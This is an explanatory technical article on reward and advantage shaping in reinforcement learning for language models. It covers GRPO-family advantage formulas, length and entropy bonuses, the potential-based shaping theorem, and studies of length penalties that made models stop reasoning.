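# Reward and advantage shaping in reinforcement learning for language models

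## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and where preferences are added

Reward shaping and advantage shaping build a designer's preferences into the reinforcement learning of a language model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. The score usually measures one thing, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. Developers often want other properties too. For example, they may want short answers because long ones are expensive, or a model that stays uncertain enough to keep trying new approaches. They add a term for the extra property either to the score (reward shaping) or to the training weight that the algorithm computes from the score (advantage shaping).

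The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a later algorithm and scores from a model of human preferences. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, popularised scoring answers by correctness alone, and most work on shaping builds on that approach.

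### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A complete answer, including any reasoning, is called a response. The model being trained is called the policy and is written $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, the probability that a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

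For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses. They differ because each token is sampled at random, so one response may reach the right answer while another makes a mistake. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, used groups of 64, while *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 16. A checker then compares each final answer with the known solution. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a response 1 if it contains the correct final answer and 0 if not. This is the outcome reward $R$, which does not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

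Training aims to maximise the expected reward, which for one prompt is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,R(x,y).$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. The policy gradient gets round the difficulty with an identity from calculus, $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient of the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

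$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

A few samples are enough to estimate an average. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ makes response $y$ more probable, and the reward sets how far to move. The checker only has to return a number, so it does not need to be differentiable.

In this raw form the method learns slowly. A wrong answer has reward 0, so it drops out of the average altogether, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, note that the estimate is also very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a reference value, the baseline $b$, from the reward. The difference $A=R-b$ is the advantage. A response that did better than the baseline has a positive advantage, and the update raises its probability; a response that did worse has a negative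 one, and the update lowers it. The size of the push is proportional to the size of the advantage:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x),$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group and $\eta$ the learning rate. Subtracting a baseline does not change the direction of the update on average. The subtracted part is $b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y|x)$, which equals $b$ times the gradient of 1, since probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The argument needs only that the baseline for a response does not depend on that response.

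The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same advantage multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. In a correct answer, a useful step therefore gets the same weight as a pointless digression.

### Three formulas for the advantage

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, learns its baseline with a second network, the critic, which is usually about as large as the policy. Using the average score of a group of the policy's own attempts at the same prompt as the baseline takes less compute. Methods without a critic now dominate practice, according to Yang and colleagues. Three of these methods differ only in how they turn the group's rewards into advantages.

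$$\text{RLOO:}\quad A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

$$\text{Dr. GRPO:}\quad A_i=R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

$$\text{GRPO:}\quad A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the mean reward of the other responses as the baseline for each response. Leaving out a response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought RLOO to the training of language models on human preferences, where it outperformed PPO on every dataset and model they tried.

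Dr. GRPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, uses the mean reward of the whole group as its baseline, including the response being scored. This baseline is not independent of that response, but Liu and colleagues show that multiplying the advantages by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly those of RLOO, so the two methods differ only by a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread around the mean.

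If only the first of four responses in a group is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$.

| Response | Reward | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Each wrong one | 0 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

In every column the upward push on the correct response is three times the downward push on each wrong one, so within this group the formulas differ only in overall scale. Across groups, they also differ in how they weight prompts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies the centred rewards by about 2.3 here, by 2 when half the answers are right, and by about 4.1 when one answer in sixteen is right. Prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves therefore gain weight relative to those in between. Liu and colleagues call this a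 difficulty bias and drop the division for that reason. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual fix, which is to add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group, though the policy learns nothing from that prompt in either case.

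The original GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length before averaging over the group, which in effect spreads the response's advantage across its tokens. Each token of a wrong 200-token answer is then pushed down four times as hard as each token of a wrong 800-token answer. Per token, short correct answers are reinforced more than long ones, and long wrong answers are penalized less than short ones. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which omits both divisions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO curbed that growth and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter. All five open-source PPO implementations they inspected also divided by length, although the PPO objective doesn't, so their developers had built in a length preference, apparently without intending to.

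GRPO and Dr. GRPO also keep clipping, a safeguard from PPO that limits the size of each update. A token's advantage determines whether the update raises or lowers its probability. Once the probability has moved in that direction by more than a set fraction, moving it further no longer improves the objective.

### Length and entropy

Any measurable property of a response other than its correctness can serve as a metric. Two such metrics account for most of the shaping in the literature.

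Response length is the number of tokens in a response. Developers care about it mainly because longer responses take more computation. The model has to run once for every token it writes, so doubling the length at least doubles the computation and makes the user wait longer. Longer responses also increase the computation needed for training, since the policy must write every response in every group. Yang and colleagues observe that extra tokens let a model reason and correct itself, which can improve accuracy on complex tasks, but that excessive length leads to verbosity and accumulating errors.

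Token entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are at one step:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v|s_t)\,\log\pi_\theta(v|s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, one token at 97 percent and three others at 1 percent each give about 0.17, and two equally likely tokens give 0.69. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, all equally likely, would give 11.8. Averaging over the tokens of a response yields one figure for the whole. High entropy means that the model is uncertain about what to write next. It does not mean that the model is wrong, and a model can write a false answer with an entropy close to zero.

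Entropy matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy produces, so the policy has to explore. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of sixteen responses contains at least one correct response about 15 percent of the time. In the other cases there is nothing to reinforce. The chance shrinks if training has narrowed the policy until it writes nearly the same response sixteen times, and identical rewards give zero advantages. Many developers therefore add an entropy bonus to keep the policy from narrowing too early. It is unclear how much this helps. Yang and colleagues cite strong results both with and without such bonuses, and they warn that too large a weight simply adds randomness.

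### Adding a preference to the reward or to the advantage

Reward shaping adds a term to the reward before the algorithm computes advantages. The formulas above then use $R+\lambda\,m(y)$ as the reward, where $m(y)$ is a metric and $\lambda$ is a coefficient the designer chooses. Yang and colleagues list response length, format, style, grammar and step-by-step progress among the targets of such terms. Most such terms can change which policy is best, though potential-based shaping provably cannot.

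Advantage shaping leaves the reward unchanged and modifies the advantage computed from it. The designer may add a term, giving $A+\lambda\,m(y)$, or multiply the advantage by a weight. Because the change is made after the reward is used, it can also differ from token to token within a response. Shen and colleagues make the same distinction, classifying methods by whether they alter the reward or its conversion into a training weight.

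Under GRPO, adding a preference before the division by the standard deviation gives different advantages from adding it after. Suppose the four responses in the example are 600, 200, 400 and 800 tokens long, for an average of 500. A designer who prefers brevity adds 0.01 for every 100 tokens a response is below the average and subtracts 0.01 for every 100 tokens above it. The next table shows the advantages when this small bonus is added before the division and when it is added after.

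| Response | Length | Outcome reward | Length bonus | No bonus | Bonus in the reward | Bonus in the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 1 | −0.01 | 1.732 | 1.730 | 1.722 |
| Wrong | 200 | 0 | +0.03 | −0.577 | −0.514 | −0.547 |
| Wrong | 400 | 0 | +0.01 | −0.577 | −0.561 | −0.567 |
| Wrong | 800 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.577 | −0.655 | −0.607 |

The designer's length bonus differs by 0.06 between the shortest response and the longest. That difference stays at 0.06 if the bonus is added to the advantage, but grows to 0.14 if it is added to the reward, because GRPO then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with one correct answer in sixteen, it would grow to roughly 0.25. The effective strength of the bonus therefore changes as the policy improves and its success rates shift, even though the coefficient stays fixed. When the responses in a group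 are all correct or all wrong, only the length bonus makes their rewards differ, so its coefficient cancels out. *LEAD* (2026) derives this result for groups of correct answers.

Adding the bonus after the division does not solve the problem. When the bonus is part of the reward, the division scales it and the correctness reward equally, so their ratio stays at 0.06 to 1 in any group that contains both right and wrong answers. When the bonus is added afterwards, it stays at 0.06 while the division enlarges the gap between right and wrong answers. That gap is 2.3 in the group of four and would be 4.1 with one right answer in sixteen, so the bonus counts for less on the harder prompt. Under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide, both placements give the same advantages in this example: 0.74, −0.22, −0.24 and −0.28.

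A preference can also be added to the training loss itself. One common term, the KL penalty, has been used in both the reward and the loss. It measures how far the policy has drifted from a fixed reference model and discourages further drift. PPO-based training on human preferences subtracts this penalty from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains a side effect of this move. The reward is divided by the standard deviation but a term in the loss is not, so the term's effective coefficient changes with the policy. The same paper finds that the coefficient needed by a bonus for rare answers depends on where the bonus is added, so a coefficient that worked in one place is a poor guide for another.

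Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that a broad class of changes to the advantage amounts to maximising a different reward, so the two kinds of shaping are less distinct in theory than their arithmetic suggests. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards is an example. Ignoring clipping, it trains the policy to maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than $p$, the probability of a correct answer. Both rise together on a single prompt, but $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is steeper near $p=0$ and $p=1$, which produces the difficulty bias by giving more weight to prompts the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

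### Fixing the direction in advance

The length bonus in the example was too small to outweigh the checker's verdict. If it were nine times larger and added to the reward, the 200-token wrong answer would have a positive advantage, and training would make that answer more probable because it is short. If the bonus were added to the advantage instead, it would have to be about twenty times larger to have the same effect. The size of the bonus's coefficient determines when this happens, and its sign reflects an assumption that shorter answers are better.

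Such an assumption is a directional preference, which Chen and colleagues call "higher-is-better" or "lower-is-better". They argue that, without careful tuning, either preference can push a metric up or down without improving accuracy. They say high-entropy responses tend to be exploratory and sometimes solve hard problems, while low-entropy responses are more accurate on most questions within the model's ability. A bonus with a fixed sign favors one of these for all prompts and all stages of training. Their method, CANON, uses the correctness of the sampled responses to set the direction.

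A preference for shorter responses can rest on a misleading correlation. Liu and colleagues measured responses to 500 mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning from correctness scores. Correct responses averaged about 5,000 characters and incorrect ones about 8,200. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard questions call for longer responses and also produce more errors. If they are right, a designer who assumes that long reasoning causes mistakes and penalises length uniformly would most discourage long responses on the problems that most need them.

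Experiments are needed to determine whether that happens, and how badly. Most published experiments use small open models on mathematics and logic problems, where answers are easy to check automatically, and their results may not carry over to larger models or to tasks without a clear right answer. They can test what a model learns when its designer has decided in advance whether a higher or lower value of a metric is better.

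## Which added rewards leave the goal unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The program received a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the part that led back. Randløv and Alstrøm remark that their reward function "actually rewarded" this behaviour (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

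Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each move to the right. A step right and a step back left now earn 2 and −1, a total of 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move to the left, the round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus, while moves towards the goal still earn an immediate positive reward.

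### The potential-based form

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who took up the bicycle example in 1999, turned this repair into a general theorem. They describe a task by its states and actions. In state $s$ the policy takes action $a$, receives a reward and arrives in state $s'$. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which usually expresses a guess about how promising the state is. Each step then earns an extra reward equal to the change in potential:

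$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\gamma=1$ means no discounting. Under the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without the added term for any $\Phi$, even a badly mistaken one.

The reason is a cancellation. Along a trajectory that passes through the states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_N$, with $\gamma=1$, the added terms are $\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$, then $\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the general case:

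$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i F(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1})=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The policy cannot affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because the trajectory starts at $s_0$. If the other term, which has the factor $\gamma^N$, vanishes, the returns of all trajectories from the same start shift by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In a task that never ends, this term vanishes when $\gamma<1$ because $\gamma^N$ shrinks to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell derived the result differently, using the expected future reward of each action. Shaping lowers this expected reward by $\Phi(s)$ for every action available in $s$, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same shift occurs under any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

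In tasks that end, the potential of every end state must also be zero. The last step then cancels whatever the trajectory has gained from shaping. Grześ shows what can go wrong otherwise with an example of two possible end states, one with reward 0 and potential 1000, the other with reward 100 and potential 10. Without discounting, entering the first now gives 1000 and entering the second gives 110, so the policy learns to prefer the state with no reward. The same reversal happens for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed withholding the bonus on the last step instead, but that leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum, which causes the same problem. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the condition also applies to episodes that training cuts off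 after a fixed number of steps.

### Necessary for whom, and useful when

Researchers often call the potential-based form necessary as well as sufficient. Müller and Kudenko explain that it is necessary when the designer assumes nothing about a task's rewards and transitions, because any other form of added reward will change the best policy in some task.

For a particular task, other added terms can also leave the best policy unchanged. Doubling every reward does so, for example, though the added term is generally not a difference of potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses this wider set. It estimates the future value of both the task reward and the bonus, and corrects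 the bonus only where it would change which action is best. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare, the method did better than an uncorrected exploration bonus, while earlier optimum-preserving methods did not.

That comparison also shows that the theorem covers where learning should end up, but not how fast it gets there. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several standard algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the program's value estimates at $\Phi$ instead of their usual initial values. Such shaping can therefore speed up learning or slow it down. Müller and Kudenko used the best conceivable potential, the true value of each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. The program converged quickly when its initial estimates were 0, but still had not converged after 100,000 training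 steps when they were −1 or 1.

Rewards that aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimum sometimes work very well. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for small grid-world games. In a game where the agent must find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3 percent without shaping to 97.6 percent after several rounds of revision. In another, where the agent must cross a gap in a lava barrier, rewards written in a single attempt cut success from 64 to 38 percent. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their rewards preserve the optimum, and they warn that a bonus given at every step can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of an episode.

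### What the theorem means for a language model

In text generation, the state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Each response is a trajectory that starts at the prompt $x$ and ends at an end marker or at the token limit. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) restates the conditions for potentials that depend on the whole history, as they must here: shaping has to use the same discount as the task, and the final potential has to be zero. With $\gamma=1$, the usual choice for language models, the added terms of any response then sum to

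$$0-\Phi(x)=-\Phi(x).$$

This number is the same for every response in a group. Suppose the potential is an estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer, starts at 0.25, and changes after each sentence. The table shows three responses, with advantages computed as in Dr. GRPO.

| Response | Potentials | Added terms | Sum | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | +0.50, −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
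| Long, correct | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25, 0.75, 0 | +0.25, −0.25, +0.50, −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Wrong | 0.25, 0.50, 0.10, 0 | +0.25, −0.40, −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.67 |

Without shaping, the rewards would be 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages would be the same. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant that shaping adds, and the standard deviation in GRPO's denominator does not change when all rewards shift together. Potential-based shaping therefore has no effect on training if the algorithm uses only one total reward per response. This also holds with a KL penalty. The optimal policy under this penalty spreads probability over many responses, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that the invariance extends to such policies when $\gamma=1$ and each action has a fixed result.

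Shaping can still redistribute credit within a response. From any point onwards, the remaining added terms sum to minus the current potential. An algorithm that credits each token with the rewards that follow it therefore uses $R-\Phi(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text before the token. That text is fixed when the model draws the token, so $\Phi(s_t)$ acts as a baseline, and a well-chosen baseline makes the update less noisy. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the idea to conversations. Its potential is zero at the start and end, so each conversation keeps its original total reward. A turn receives credit when it raises the potential, and the last turn receives the outcome reward minus the credit already given. The method trains with PPO, which can use a separate reward for each turn. Standard GRPO can't do this because it gives every token of a response the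 same advantage, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem.

Developers who want finer-grained credit in GRPO sometimes add a term directly to each token's advantage, but the guarantee no longer holds in that case. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution into six segments and sampled continuations from every cut to estimate the chance of success. They credited each segment with the change in that estimate, which has the same form as a difference of potentials. In one set of experiments, they centred the credits within each response and added them to the advantages of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With a small weight on the credits, accuracy stayed within 3 points of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but with a large weight it ended 12.4 points lower. A credit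 attached to a single token multiplies only that token's gradient, so credits that cancel when summed over a response do not cancel in the update.

In a separate comparison with ordinary GRPO at an equal budget of generated tokens, the continuations used 91 percent of the budget. This left enough tokens for 50 updates, compared with 584 for GRPO, and final accuracy was 14.3 points lower.

### Why a length penalty cannot qualify

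A potential-based term cannot make a short response outscore an equally correct long one, because it changes both totals by $-\Phi(x)$. For example, a penalty of 0.001 per token corresponds to a potential of −0.001 times the number of tokens written so far. In an 800-token response, each of the first 799 tokens then lowers the total by 0.001. The final potential has to be zero, so the last token adds 0.799, which cancels the whole penalty. *Length Value Model* (2026), which trains a model to predict length token by token, likewise concludes that using such predictions as a potential does not directly reward short outputs.

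A length penalty that is not cancelled out later in the response therefore changes the objective. The developer may want that change, but the theorem does not rule out harm from a penalty that is too strong, and in some training runs models stopped reasoning under such penalties. An entropy bonus also changes the objective if it adds more total reward to some complete responses than to others.

### Does MeRLa preserve the optimum?

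Some published claims of invariance have turned out to be false. A 2015 method learned a potential from arbitrary advice during training, and its inventors said that starting this potential at zero guaranteed an unchanged optimum. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified a flaw in the proof and showed in experiments that the method could settle on a worse policy. The fault had not shown up in the original tests because they used only good advice. Once Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning.

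Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes a similar claim for a method called MeRLa. It starts from a reward model trained on human preferences and adds a learned term:

$$\hat R(x,y)=R_{\text{base}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\Phi(x,y),\qquad \alpha=0.3.$$

Here $\Phi(x,y)$ is the added term itself, not a potential. A small neural network computes it from numerical summaries of the prompt and the complete response. Chu trains the network to keep its output close to a sum of token-level differences, $\sum_t[\gamma\varphi(x,y_{\le t})-\varphi(x,y_{<t})]$, where $\varphi$ is the potential, but the network's design does not force the output to be a difference of potentials.

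Chu's formula does not require the final potential to be zero. With $\gamma=1$, the added rewards sum to $\varphi(x,y)-\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x,y)$ can be any function of the finished response. A length penalty fits this form if $\varphi$ is minus the penalty for a complete response and zero everywhere else, and any other response-level reward fits in the same way. Chu reports that the learned term ended up very close to the required form, with a loss of 0.0034, but this is not evidence of invariance because the form doesn't exclude any response-level reward.

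The proof goes wrong at the same place. The sum does depend only on the initial and terminal states, but it doesn't follow that the extra term "does not depend on the policy", because the terminal state is the finished response, which the policy generates. Grześ's two end states are a counterexample to this step, and a similar one is easy to build for MeRLa. Suppose the base reward is 0.60 for one response and 0.50 for another, and the learned term is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The shaped rewards are then 0.60 and 0.65, which reverses the order of the two responses.

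Chu states the theorem for $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, but the formula adds up the token-level terms without weighting later ones by powers of $\gamma$, so the potentials in the middle do not cancel. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a constant potential of 0.5, each token contributes −0.005. The sum is −1 for a response of 200 tokens and −4 for one of 800. Setting the final potential to zero would lower both sums by about 0.5 and leave the gap of 3, which amounts to a length penalty.

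The reported gains also suggest that MeRLa's added reward does not meet the theorem's conditions. Chu trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO in groups of eight, and MeRLa raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5 to 53.4 percent. A term that met the conditions with $\gamma=1$ would have added the same constant to all eight rewards and changed nothing. Chu also trains the network to make the shaped reward separate preferred responses from rejected ones, which a constant shift cannot do for two responses to the same prompt. Removing that part of the training hurt results more than removing either of the other two loss terms. MeRLa is better understood as a second reward model added to the first. It may well be a good one, but Chu's further claim that it cannot reduce expected performance depends on the invariance theorem, which does not apply here.

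A learned potential preserves the guarantee if the method enforces the conditions. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) learns a potential for simulated robot tasks from a model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal, and sets it to zero in every terminal state. Wrong judgements can then slow the robot's learning without changing which policy is best. *TACO* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, rewards changes in a potential estimated by probing the model partway through a task, but applies these rewards to whole groups under GRPO's normalisation. The paper therefore cites the theorem to support the form of its reward, and says that the theorem does not guarantee an unchanged optimum for the method as a whole.

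## Length penalties that made a model stop reasoning

Developers penalise length because reasoning models often keep writing after they have found their answer. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) located the sentence where a model first stated its final answer. Across four open models and six mathematics benchmarks, close to 45 percent of the reasoning came after that sentence, and most of it rechecked the answer without changing it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept its first complete answer 96 percent of the time. The extra checking can also lower accuracy by using up the token limit. When the same model reached a limit of 8,192 tokens, its unfinished reasoning already contained the right answer in 23 percent of cases.

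A moderate length penalty sometimes makes a model more accurate while shortening its responses. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained the same models under penalties of different strengths. Without a penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.5 percent of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and wrote over 12,000 tokens per response. The best penalised version solved 24.7 percent and wrote about 6,600 tokens per response. In many of their comparisons, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length, which means a penalty can be too strong. The best strength varied with the model and the method, so developers have to find it by trial.

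### Eleven rewards for one model

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied what happens when the trial goes wrong. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems under 11 reward configurations. Every run used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and was meant to last 1,200 steps. Their general reward is

$$r=c+c\,\alpha f(\ell)-(1-c)\,\beta f(\ell)+r_{\text{format}},\qquad f(\ell)=1-\frac{\ell}{L}.$$

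Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $L$ is the limit of 8,192. $\alpha$ sets the bonus for short correct answers, and $\beta$ sets the size of the length term for wrong ones. The format reward is 1 if the response properly marks off its reasoning and its final answer, and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.3$, a correct answer that uses a quarter of the limit earns 1.225 before the format reward.

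In the most informative experiment, Lee and colleagues held $\alpha$ at 0.3 and changed only $\beta$. They reported two runs with different random seeds for $\beta=0$ and one run for each other value. Before training, the model scored 88.8 percent on MATH-500 and averaged 5,553 tokens per response. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by average tokens per response.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
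|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2 / 5,142 | 87.8 / 4,753 | 89.2 / 4,666 | 88.0 / 4,793 | 88.2 / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.8 / 2,778 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 86.8 / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0 / 3,937 | 80.6 / 1,634 | 76.0 / 1,598 | 83.8 / 1,823 | 87.6 / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 67.8 / 970 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 62.8 / 832 | 82.8 / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8 / 2,571 | 55.8 / 984 | 62.4 / 881 | 56.0 / 594 | 67.8 / 1,392 |
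| 1,200 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 59.6 / 591 | 65.8 / 901 | 61.8 / 991 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that any positive $\beta$ leads to collapse, even one thirty times smaller than $\alpha$, and that setting $\beta=0$ lowers the risk without removing it. The table could also mean that all five runs followed much the same path at different speeds. In each run, accuracy held up until responses averaged about 2,500 tokens and fell once they were shorter. The first run with $\beta=0$ may not have gone as far along that path by step 1,200.

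### What counts as a collapse

Lee and colleagues consider a run collapsed when its average reasoning length falls below a threshold (500 tokens on MATH-500) and its accuracy stays at least 5 percent below its peak for 200 steps or more. Readers cannot check the length condition against the table because its token counts include the written-out solution. For example, they date the collapse of the $\beta=0.10$ run to step 1,000, when its responses averaged 1,392 tokens. That run meets the criterion only if about 900 of those tokens came after the reasoning.

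The surviving run with $\beta=0$ ended 4.2 points below its peak, just inside the limit. It lost more on harder problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad-style questions, its score fell from 55.3 percent before training to 33.2 percent, close to the 30.1 to 32.5 percent scored by three collapsed runs. On MATH-Hard, however, it scored 70.9 percent, while those three runs scored at most 46.8 percent.

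Across the study, Lee and colleagues report a collapse in all 8 cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers, but in only 1 of the 6 cases where the length term covered correct answers alone, was a simple threshold, or was absent. These 14 cases come from 11 configurations, which the paper divides into four published rewards and seven variants, though it prints only nine formulas. Counting both runs with $\beta=0$, a reader can identify ten of the cases, six collapses from the first group and four cases from the second. Repeat runs may account for the other four, though the paper does not say so. Its total of 528 GPU-hours covers 11 runs at 48 hours each, while 14 would have taken 672.

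One of the eight cases also seems to be in the wrong group. GRPO-LEAD, a published reward, gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length, according to the formula that Lee and colleagues print, yet training with it still collapsed. Moving this case to the other group changes the collapse counts to 7 of 7 and 2 of 7. If the 14 cases were independent runs, chance would produce a split as lopsided as the original about 3 times in 1,000, and one as lopsided as the corrected split about 10 times in 1,000.

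Those odds exaggerate the case against penalising wrong answers, because the groups differ in other ways too. The safer group includes training on correctness alone, which has no length term to go wrong. The $\beta$ experiment is a fairer comparison, but it has only five runs, four of which collapsed. Even if $\beta$ made no difference, there would be a 40% chance that the one run that didn't collapse had $\beta=0$.

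### How a tiny coefficient can have a large effect

A coefficient of 0.01 could nevertheless matter, because the coefficient of a length term cancels out when every answer in a group is wrong. In their analysis, Lee and colleagues write the reward of a wrong answer as $r=-\beta\ell$, so that longer wrong answers lose more. The mean reward of an all-wrong group is $-\beta\bar\ell$ and the standard deviation is $\beta\sigma_\ell$, where $\bar\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths. GRPO then computes

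$$A_i=\frac{-\beta\ell_i+\beta\bar\ell}{\beta\sigma_\ell}=\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_i}{\sigma_\ell},$$

and $\beta$ has disappeared. Four wrong answers of 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 tokens have a mean length of 1,100 and a standard deviation of about 224. Their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether $\beta$ is 0.3 or 0.0003. Training therefore favours the 800-token answer, although it is wrong.

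The same coefficient has almost no effect in a group that also contains correct answers. If 12 of 16 responses are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is at least 0.43, almost all of it from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. With $\beta=0.01$ and lengths measured as a fraction of the limit, the 600-token difference between the shortest and longest wrong answers above would change the advantage by less than 0.002. In the all-wrong group, the same difference changes the advantage by 2.68, more than a thousand times as much.

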